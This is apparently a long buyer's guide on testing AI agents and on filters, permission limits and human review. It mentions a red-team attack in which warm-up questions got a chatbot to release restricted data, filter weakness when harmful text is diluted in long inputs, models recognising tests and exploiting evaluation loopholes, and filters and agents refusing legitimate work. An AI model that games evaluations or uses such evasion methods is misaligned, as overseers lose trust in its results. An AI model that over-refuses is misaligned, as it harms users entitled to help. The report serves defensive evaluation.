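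A target of 76% is very low for most businesses. It permits up to 24 failures in every 100 cases, or 24,000 a month for the insurer. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. Even in Sonnet 5's better result, about 16% of the verdicts it issued without review were wrong. At the insurer's volume, that would be about 11,000 wrong cases a month that nobody checked.

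Chatrath and colleagues also assumed, without testing any clinicians, that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. On that assumption, having clinicians decide every case would be more reliable than any use of the agents, so using the agents saves labour but reduces accuracy. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, the average share of cases sent to review would rise from 53% to 76%, and no system could exceed 77.5% reliability while doing any of the work alone. Buyers should ask for the lowest reviewer success rate at which an agent still qualifies, which this method provides. It was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4.

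The amount of review needed also rose sharply when runs with a serious procedural fault counted as failures. About 22% of runs had such a fault, sometimes alongside a correct verdict. Counting them as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70%. For two Gemini systems, the rate needed to meet the 76% target rose from about 38% to 100%.

The researchers expected their method to do better than a cruder rule that also sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician, whatever the agent's confidence. On average, the cruder rule needed slightly less review (49% against 53%). Before relying on an agent's stated confidence, the insurer should try an equally simple rule, such as sending every refusal to a handler.

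Scale AI stands to gain if buyers want more elaborate evaluations, but the paper does report the results that went against expectations. The evidence covers one kind of work on one test set, so the percentages are a poor guide to insurance claims. The procedure is statistically sound, and an insurer can use it without buying anything from Scale AI, provided it measures how good its own handlers are instead of assuming it knows.

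### What outside testers did in Singapore

The broadest public account of outside testing comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 12 of the 17 applications served their organisations' own staff and five served outside users. Twelve kept a person in the loop. Participants cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and content safety. Because no organisation had suitable test data to hand, they rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications for outside users.

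One participant was a multinational insurer with a public chatbot that gives road safety advice. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that the testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. The firm used an LLM to write 10,000 questions from the chatbot's main source, a document of about 200 pages. It added 100,000 questions on related matters that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attacks. An LLM judge compared the answers with the source text, and ordinary code checked the citations.

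Many of the apparent errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions, which the insurer would fix differently from false advice. Invented answers were frequent but hard to verify, because the testers could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The testers found the LLM judge unreliable without further safeguards and used human graders to check it.

The work took about eight hours of the insurer's time and 38 hours of the testers', plus less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models. That is little time and money, but 10,000 questions drawn from 200 pages overlap heavily. They also reflect what the document covers, which may differ from what drivers ask.

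At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended when to examine the patient again. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the testing firm, SoftServe, did not need an LLM judge because medical experts had recorded the correct answers for about 100 past reports. SoftServe wrote code to compare eight extracted facts and the final recommendation with those answers. Checking the facts revealed errors in some cases where the recommendation was right. It also suggested a fix, because extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once.

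The experts were needed both before and after the test began. SoftServe had turned the medical guidelines into code, but the code did not cover a few unusual patients, so a test without experts could have marked a correct recommendation as wrong. The teams also concluded that 100 reports were too few to represent the variety of real ones. In a statement reported by The Straits Times, the pilot's organisers called human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results.

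The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 further cases. Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results remain confidential, regulators give no approval, and testing firms may use the sandbox to win business. Participants must publish their methods, difficulties and costs, but they need not report whether testing reduced failures after release.

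No one has shown that a different tester would have reached the same conclusions. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for accreditation of testing firms and for standards under which two testers of the same system would get the same outcome. Meanwhile, a buyer can check a tester by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the tester finds. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* describes a Singapore trial in which an AI agent correctly identified inactive pages and filler text planted in government websites. Agents in the trial also ran safety tests on chatbots at scale, but made some errors.

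Independence is a reason to pay for an outside tester, even one without accreditation. In a comparable scheme run by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, the participating companies carried out all the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the regulator's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. A vendor testing its own product knows it best but also has the most to lose from a bad result.

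### What red teaming adds

A random sample of claims is unlikely to include an attempt to cheat the agent. If one message in 100,000 is an attack, 600 sampled messages have less than a 1% chance of containing one. Red teamers deliberately try to make the agent fail, and can combine conditions that rarely occur together.

*CityInsights*, a case study from the Singapore sandbox, describes tests of a chatbot at City Developments, a property company. The chatbot gave managers business data according to their access rights. Before launch, the testing firm Knovel Engineering tried seven user accounts against four areas of data, in about 1,000 interactions. The chatbot generally blocked direct requests for restricted data, and in a new session it also refused an indirect request. It complied when the tester asked several legitimate questions before making the same indirect request, though neither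 the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough on its own.

The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that simulated conversations with Changi Airport's chatbot also uncovered behaviour that fixed tests often miss. A red team at the insurer might ask several routine questions about its own claim, then ask the agent to "confirm" how much the insurer paid a neighbour.

The share of attacks that succeed in testing doesn't measure how often the system will fail in ordinary use. For the road safety chatbot, Verify AI trained substitute models to find the prompts most likely to break it, so the success rate would depend on how well those models searched as well as how weak the chatbot was. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and a report could correctly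 give either figure as the success rate. The insurer should ask how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the system, and how much harm the worst success could have caused.

A red team may find nothing because it lacks the right knowledge. Knovel's testers were not finance experts and struggled to write effective attacks on financial data. The insurer should put its own fraud investigators, who know how dishonest claimants behave, on the team. When an attack works, the best remedy may be to remove the agent's access to the data or payment tool, because the vendor can rarely block every rewording of the attack.

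### Testing again after a change

Repairs can cause new faults. City Developments closed the gap in access control, and Knovel's second round of tests confirmed the fix. The chatbot also stopped giving inconsistent figures for the same property. But it had started refusing to explain its reasoning, although it had explained it properly before. Repeating only the attacks that had succeeded would not have revealed this new fault.

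How much a buyer has to retest depends on what changed. Under the rules Chatrath and colleagues propose, a buyer that changes only its target or its estimate of review costs can recalculate from existing results. If it changes the definition of success, it can mark the saved runs again, as long as the logs contain the information needed to apply the new definition. If the model, instructions, tools or mix of cases change materially, the buyer has to run the agent again. For the insurer, a new policy wording counts as such a change, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

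Comparing only the total number of failures can hide new errors. Suppose the insurer tests the old and new models on the same 600 claims, and each gets 12 wrong. If the new model's 12 errors are on claims that the old one handled correctly, some customers who used to get the right answer will now get a wrong one. The insurer should compare results claim by claim, and look first at claims that went from right to wrong.

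Old test cases help find such changes, but they are weak evidence that a version is ready for release. The insurer therefore needs a permanent set for comparing versions and a fresh held-out set for each major release. The fresh set could come from the 1,000 random cases that its handlers decide each month without seeing the agent's reply.

Later rounds of testing should take less time than the first. At JobStreet, testers spent 40 working days, 18 of them creating candidate profiles and test sets that they could partly reuse. Knovel spent about 240 hours on the property chatbot, including the second round, and City Developments spent about 50.

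### Do scores before release predict performance in use?

The most useful evidence would be a study that recorded many systems' scores before release and then measured their failure rates with real customers. Few such studies have been published, so the arguments for and against public benchmarks rest mainly on indirect evidence.

Public benchmarks are cheap, give every vendor the same questions, and can be used the same day by a buyer without test data. A large gap in scores on work similar to the buyer's probably does carry over to the buyer's own work. In the clinical-audit study, the more accurate of the 16 systems generally made fewer errors on the cases they were most confident about (a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and a summary measure of that risk). But both figures came from the same 375 cases, so the study did not test whether accuracy predicts this risk on new cases. Accuracy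 had almost no relation to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and that separation affects how many reviewers a buyer needs.

The objections apply most strongly to treating a benchmark score as an error rate. As Zhao's reading-test example showed, accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. Case descriptions written with hindsight can inflate a score, as can training the model on the test questions. The score also covers only the model, not the rest of the system.

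Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, found it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens private acceptance tests too. The insurer can reduce the problem with real message formats, realistic customer records and working copies of its tools, but it can't be sure the agent will treat a test claim like a live one.

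During procurement, a buyer can use a public benchmark to rule out a model that does much worse than its rivals on similar work. The benchmark is a poor basis for choosing between two models whose scores differ by a point, and it should not be used to approve release. The insurer can check how well its own acceptance test predicts live errors by writing down the expected error rate before the shadow run. If the test suggested 2% and handlers find 6% on live messages, the insurer should delay release and find out which kinds of case its sample left out.

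## Experiments on automatic safeguards

An agent that passes its acceptance test can still make hundreds of mistakes a month, so the insurer also needs safeguards that act on each case as the agent handles it. Vendors often sell these as "guardrails", a word that covers both filters, which check content, and permission limits, which restrict the agent's actions regardless of content. Researchers have tested filters far more often than permission limits.

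### One claim, layer by layer

Suppose a customer writes to an insurer's AI agent that a pipe has burst, attaches a plumber's invoice for $400 and asks whether the policy covers a hotel. A well-protected agent would have ten layers of safeguards.

| Layer | What it does with this claim | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Reads the message and invoice before the agent does | Abuse, off-topic requests, obvious attempts at manipulation | Mistakes the agent makes later |
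| Restriction on retrieved data | Opens only this customer's policy and claim file | Leaks of other customers' records | Misreading of the right file |
| Tool permissions and spending limits | Let the agent pay this customer, up to $500 | Large or misdirected payments | Wrong payments under the limit, false statements |
| Fixed rules | Compare amounts, dates and account numbers with the file | Wrong figures and payees | Errors of meaning |
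| Format check | Confirms that the payment request has every field | Incomplete or garbled requests | A tidy request for the wrong amount |
| Source check | Compares each statement in the reply with the policy | Invented hotel cover | Mistakes in the policy document itself |
| Trained classifier | Scores the reply for harmful content or personal data | The kinds of content in its training | Unfamiliar kinds |
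| LLM judge | Reads the reply against written instructions | Errors that rules cannot express | Errors the judge would make too |
| Log | Records every step and verdict | Nothing at the time, but staff can trace the cause | Anything it does not record |
| Fallback | Sends a blocked case to a claims handler | Cases another layer has flagged | Cases that raised no flag |

None of these layers catches unequal treatment or a slow decline, because each looks at one case at a time.

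Fixed rules are the easiest safeguards to inspect. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a set of rules that matches values in the output to the source, exactly or approximately, and then checks the arithmetic between fields. It could confirm that an invoice says $400 and that its lines add up to that amount, but not that a policy covers the work. Trained classifiers handle less exact questions. For example, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety sorts text into risk categories and gives each a severity level, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

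### When a check itself fails

If a filter crashes or times out, the system must either let the case through or stop it. The insurer should stop payments but could let a simple acknowledgement go out. Uber rejects messages that exceed its filter's length limit, which make up 2.1% of its live traffic, according to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). The same share at the insurer would be 2,100 cases a month, probably including many of the most complicated claims.

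A check that keeps running without checking what it should is more dangerous than one that crashes, because it produces no error message. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a filter that reads only the first 256 tokens (word pieces) of its input. In one test of detecting unsupported statements, the source passage comes first and the answer last. The limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens and in all longer ones, so the filter assessed only the source passage in those cases.

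Training can also produce a filter that does not work. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained detectors of two sizes five times each, and one run at each size failed. One of the failed detectors returned nothing on the 20 examples they inspected, although its training had looked normal. They warn that a component that fails to load "leaves the same trace as one with nothing ...".

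The insurer can guard against this by sending a few replies with known faults through every filter each hour and raising an alarm if any of these replies passes. The log should also record whether each check ran and how much of the text it read.

### Harmful content and long messages

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) compared 15 open filters for harmful content, counting strict and lenient settings separately. They took safe and harmful texts from 17 public safety tests and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia passages to reach lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows six of the filters.

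| Filter | Detection rate, 256 words | False alarm rate, 256 words | Detection rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 32.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 15.3% | 33.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 16.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 18.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, lenient | 56.5% | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 7.4% | 7.3% |

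The safe texts also came from safety tests, so ordinary insurance messages would probably set off fewer false alarms. Still, the two Qwen3Guard rows show that the results depend heavily on the setting. A vendor could truthfully quote the detection rate from the strict setting and the false alarm rate from the lenient one, so the buyer should ask for both rates at the setting it will use.

Across all 15 filters, detection fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Chen and colleagues traced most of the loss to dilution of the harmful text. When they filled the long inputs with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one, with settings chosen for the length, improved the average result of six filters by 22%. Four filters also gave unreadable verdicts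 on 6.5% to 40% of the longest inputs.

Google found the same weakness when it built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, so it costs very little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much.

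Delay is a smaller obstacle. In the developers' own measurements for *RealGuard* (2026), simple classifiers took 29 to 68 milliseconds per check, depending on size. Explaining a verdict added 218 to 245 milliseconds, so the insurer might request explanations only for blocked cases.

Specialised filters are not always the safer choice. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four specialised filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, whose false alarm rate averaged 33%, but they could miss more harmful content outside their documented categories. Filters that do well on fixed tests do worse against determined attackers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the most accurate filter overall scored 57 points lower on new prompts than on public ones.

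The larger problem for the claims agent is that the filters in the table screen for harmful content, which is not the relevant test. Under all of them, a polite reply that promises a hire car the policy doesn't cover counts as harmless.

### A filter built around one job

Uber's filter instead checks whether a message is within the scope of the agent's job. Pal and colleagues gave the filter several kinds of instruction and tested each on messages to and from four imaginary agents, which handled office work, chat, banking and travel. A request for the banking agent to book a flight, for example, would be out of scope.

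| Instructions given to the filter | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Good messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The allowed list, revised after errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed list plus forbidden list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

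The forbidden list did badly because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. Using both lists caught slightly more out-of-scope messages than the allowed list alone, but blocked more than twice as many good messages. The test was biased towards the allowed list because the researchers used that list to decide which messages counted as out of scope.

Uber put usefulness ahead of catching every attack when it chose a model. Its smallest candidate answered in 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved at least 99% of them, but it let through 15% of attacks, more than any other candidate did.

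Uber reports that, in live use, the filter wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. Uber measured its own system, but its method is better than most. Pal and colleagues use the share of messages blocked as a prompt for investigation and estimate errors only from cases with independently checked labels.

The filter checks the customer's messages and the agent's final reply, but not the steps in between, so it could approve a polite confirmation of a payment that should not have been made.

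### Personal data

Detectors of personal data look for text that fits a fixed pattern, such as a bank account number, or use a model to recognise names and addresses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three detectors on familiar and unfamiliar data. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns, rules and a language-processing library, found 89% of the personal data items in the familiar data and 78% in the unfamiliar data. A Qwen language model found 92% and 79%. The share of flags that were correct barely changed for either detector, so a team that reviewed only the flags would not have noticed the decline.

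The detectors also had different strengths. Presidio found every US social security number in both sets, while the language model missed 22% of names in the unfamiliar data. An insurer could use pattern matching to detect account numbers and a model to detect names.

Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, where it found 7% of the most sensitive items. Two older general models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Reviewers often disagreed about which items were most sensitive (a kappa of 0.25), so the exact figures are uncertain, but their disagreement can't explain such a wide gap. Presidio found 2% of identifiers that appeared in partial form.

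OpenAI publishes a privacy filter with 100 artificial test samples. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an independent run of that test, in which the filter found 63% of the personal data and 62% of its flags were correct. Addresses outside the English-speaking world were the largest group of misses. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, which would be a nuisance in insurance, where every claim contains several dates.

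These results are hard to rank because each detector was running at a different false alarm rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors more fairly, by setting each one to flag 0.1% of harmless real chats before measuring detection rates. The paper's own detector came first in 11 of 14 comparisons, although the team that built it also wrote the labelling rules. A buyer can ask competing vendors for results at the same false alarm rate. At 0.1%, the insurer would get about 100 false alarms a month.

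None of these detectors can identify whose data it has found, so they cannot distinguish the customer's own account number, which belongs in a payment confirmation, from a neighbour's. The insurer has to either catch leaks by comparing each detail with the customer's file or prevent them by denying the agent access to other customers' files.

### Statements the documents do not support

The usual test for this failure is RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators marked the passages that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector caught 740 of the 943 faulty answers in the test set (78%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones (10%).

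If the insurer's agent invented a policy term in 1% of replies, a detector with those rates would catch about 785 of the 1,000 faulty replies each month and flag about 9,900 good ones. The detector tested also came from the best of five training runs. However, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many faults unmarked, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

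*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that checks comparing surface wording miss inventions phrased like the source, and that generating several answers and comparing them takes extra time. In the paper's alternative, a second model reads the source and the answer, and a simple classifier trained on that model's internal state checks for inventions. This was more accurate than asking the second model to judge the answer, and buyers can use it without access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

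Training matters as well as method. In *SIRIN* (2026), adapting the small open model Qwen3-4B to the task raised its F1 score on question answering from 44 to 71. GPT-5.4-mini, working from instructions alone, scored 60. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 100.

F1 scores can badly mislead a buyer. Another detector in *SIRIN* had an F1 score of 78 on answers written from tables of data, but it was no better than chance at ranking faulty answers above clean ones. Flagging every answer would earn the same score if 64% of the answers were faulty.

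Artificial test errors can also inflate detectors' scores. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four datasets. All five scored above 80 on HaluEval, where researchers had produced the errors on purpose, and one reached 99.6. None reached 70 on errors that models had made naturally. Scores were 9 to 23 points lower when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters, as most insurance policies are.

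Mulakkayala and colleagues took 916 answers that a detector had flagged, split them into separate claims and tried three repairs. Deleting every unsupported claim kept 64% of the text, and rewriting the claims kept 80%. The third repair, substituting a sentence from the source, sometimes preserved the length but lost the meaning. In one case it replaced a remark about a restaurant's atmosphere with one about its menu.

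Deletion left the fewest faulty answers by all three LLM judges' scores, but their counts of the faulty answers that remained differed widely. After rewriting, one judge marked 65% of the answers as faulty and another marked 98%. The repairs also altered 147 of the 176 answers that had been clean. In a claims reply, the deleted sentence might be the exclusion that the customer most needs to know about, so a flagged statement about cover should go to a handler instead of an automatic editor.

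### Other languages and unfamiliar subjects

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how much worse filters for agents perform outside English. Across five small general models, detection fell by an average of only about one percentage point, even in languages with little training text. In Swahili and Amharic, false alarms also rose by about one point. But one small model changed 11% of its verdicts when the text was in Amharic. The results for two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, did not shift in any group of languages.

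*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African languages and cultures, also found that every family of filters scored highest in English. A buyer whose customers write in several languages needs test results for each language, from the exact model the filter uses.

Specialist subjects can cause more trouble than language. An early version of Anthropic's weapons filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly blocked 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers reduced these errors. In maths tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that only about a quarter of Presidio's flags were correct, because it mistook mathematical notation for personal identifiers. Policy numbers and claim codes could easily cause similar errors.

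A poor choice of harmless test cases can make a filter unusable. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) set a research detector's threshold so that it flagged 9% of artificial harmless conversations, but the same threshold flagged 91% of real ones. The insurer should run every filter silently on its own live messages before letting the filter block any.

### What model providers measured on live traffic

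Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all from its own measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filter refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to computing costs. In the newer version, a probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. This system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on 1 January 2026. Its computing cost was 3.5% of the older design's.

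A refusal rate includes both correct blocks and false alarms but leaves out misses, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% does not by itself show that the filter became more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested detection separately, with paid attackers. The filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in household insurance claims.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. At launch, it expected its filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, with a less capable model answering as a fallback. It had chosen to block almost all biology questions so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A health insurer would have noticed the earlier fallbacks, because they affected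 ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests by outsiders, the filters reduced Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. The effect was much smaller on a test of agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those diverted to the weaker model. A buyer therefore has to run its acceptance test with the filters on, and should log which model answered each case.

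Customers do not always know that a filter has acted. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's restrictions, which covered work to develop advanced language models, originally took effect without any notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made it visible. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has answered, including those blocked by its biology filter.

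OpenAI's published safety scores for GPT-5.6 come from tests run without its system-level safeguards, on cases chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a buyer cannot use them to calculate an error rate for the finished service.

### Limits that hold whatever the content

A $500 cap stops a $5,000 payment even if every filter has approved it, because a cap, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise that the payment is bad. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can misuse a credential the agent never received, however capable the agent is.

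*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which a limit can apply. For the burst-pipe claim, the insurer could decide which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the payment tool, whom it may pay and how much, which fields of the customer's record it receives, and what authority it may pass to another agent.

The strength of a limit depends on what enforces it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) compares several research designs. Progent checks the details of each tool call against written rules. CaMeL works out the sequence of steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, so text hidden in an invoice cannot add a payment. TaskShield uses a language model to judge whether each step fits the task, so it can be fooled much as a filter can.

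CaMeL's protection assumes that the user is honest. The insurer's users are its claimants, some of whom lie, so the insurer would still need the cap. Designs like CaMeL also depend on tracking where each piece of data came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) warns that this tracking is easy to get wrong at the boundaries between systems, and that deliberate exceptions are hard to audit.

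Limits can also prevent agents from completing tasks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that broad permissions help an agent finish its task but leave it with authority it doesn't need, while permissions estimated for each task can turn out too narrow.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, tested a system that grants permissions for one task at a time. A language model drafts a short-lived permission, and ordinary code checks it before any action takes effect. The system blocked the violations they tested and rejected no legitimate actions, but the insurer's claims may need combinations of permissions that the tests did not include.

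The insurer can itself measure how much the limits hinder the agent by running the same claims with and without them and recording how many the agent completes correctly, how many it wrongly refuses and how long each takes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends similar measures and notes that the field has not agreed on a standard set.

Staff also have to handle every case the system refuses. If filters and limits together hand over 5% of cases, the claims handlers receive 5,000 a month. At ten minutes each, that is more than 830 hours of work, or about six full-time staff. An insurer that has not hired them will leave customers waiting for answers, and will soon be strongly tempted to loosen the filters.

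## Experiments on human review

Filters and permission limits send difficult cases to claims handlers, which protects customers only if the handlers notice the agent's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes them less likely to do so. The surveys showed that human review is common but not how many errors it catches. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving people AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

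### Forms of review and what they need

| Form of review | At the insurer | What it can prevent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A handler approves each payment before the agent makes it | Harm from any mistake the handler notices | It takes time on every case, and approval can become a habit |
| Review of uncertain cases | A handler decides claims on which the agent reports low confidence | The same harm, but only in the selected cases | Confident mistakes go straight through |
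| Random sampling afterwards | Handlers check 1,000 closed cases a month | Repeats of the same mistake | The customer has already received the wrong answer |
| Power to override or stop | A supervisor can reverse a decision or halt all payments | The spread of a fault | Someone has to notice the fault first |

A buyer can combine these forms of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching them to the stakes and keeping individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

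*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS), lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. They also need enough time and expertise.

Reviewers' main needs depend on the form of review. Handlers who approve payments are short of time because a customer is waiting. Those who take the uncertain claims need the most expertise because they get the hardest cases. Anyone checking a sample needs the log of what the agent did, since the final reply may look fine even if the agent made a mistake. A supervisor who can stop payments needs to be able to use that authority even on a busy day. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls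 for a formal right to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal".

### Doctors with wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and they could choose whether to consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

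The scores average all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the drop on those was about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have such a baseline, and incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

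Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, though how much is unclear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

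A larger study of skin diagnosis, with nearly 800 participants, found more resilience. It was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, reports that a language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors held steady even with bad advice, while medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did.

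Studies may disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked in their own field than when online workers judged matters they had no stake in. The Pakistani doctors are a counterexample, since diagnosis is part of their field.

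### Office and public-sector decisions

The task in the largest of these experiments is close to the work of claims handlers, who spend much of their day comparing figures with documents. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw a table and a figure, and marked the figure right or wrong. The researchers scored seven tables per person, four of which came with a wrong figure.

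The workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, even though the rules were on the screen. No comparison group worked without suggestions, so the low rate may reflect a hard task more than misplaced trust in the suggestions. Either way, a handler at the insurer would probably notice a payment of $4,000 on a $400 invoice but could easily miss a reply that misapplies an exclusion.

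Reviewing prose may be harder still. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and omissions were about as hard to spot as false statements. This study is the closest match to the agent's letters about cover.

Unequal treatment is a different problem, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan, and received a payment based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier exercise. Some decided alone, while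 others saw recommendations from either a model that ignored gender and nationality or one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fairer model and the biased one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased model. The fairer model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed 55% of the AI's advice, while choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched it about half the time. The professionals often overruled the AI, but not in the cases where doing so would have made the outcome fairer.

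Whether advice is attributed to a person or an AI can also affect how well reviewers correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to an AI rather than a person. An agent that wrongly refuses claims is also too harsh, so the insurer might try hiding the source of a proposed refusal from the handler who reviews it.

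*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots did help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

### Measures meant to help reviewers

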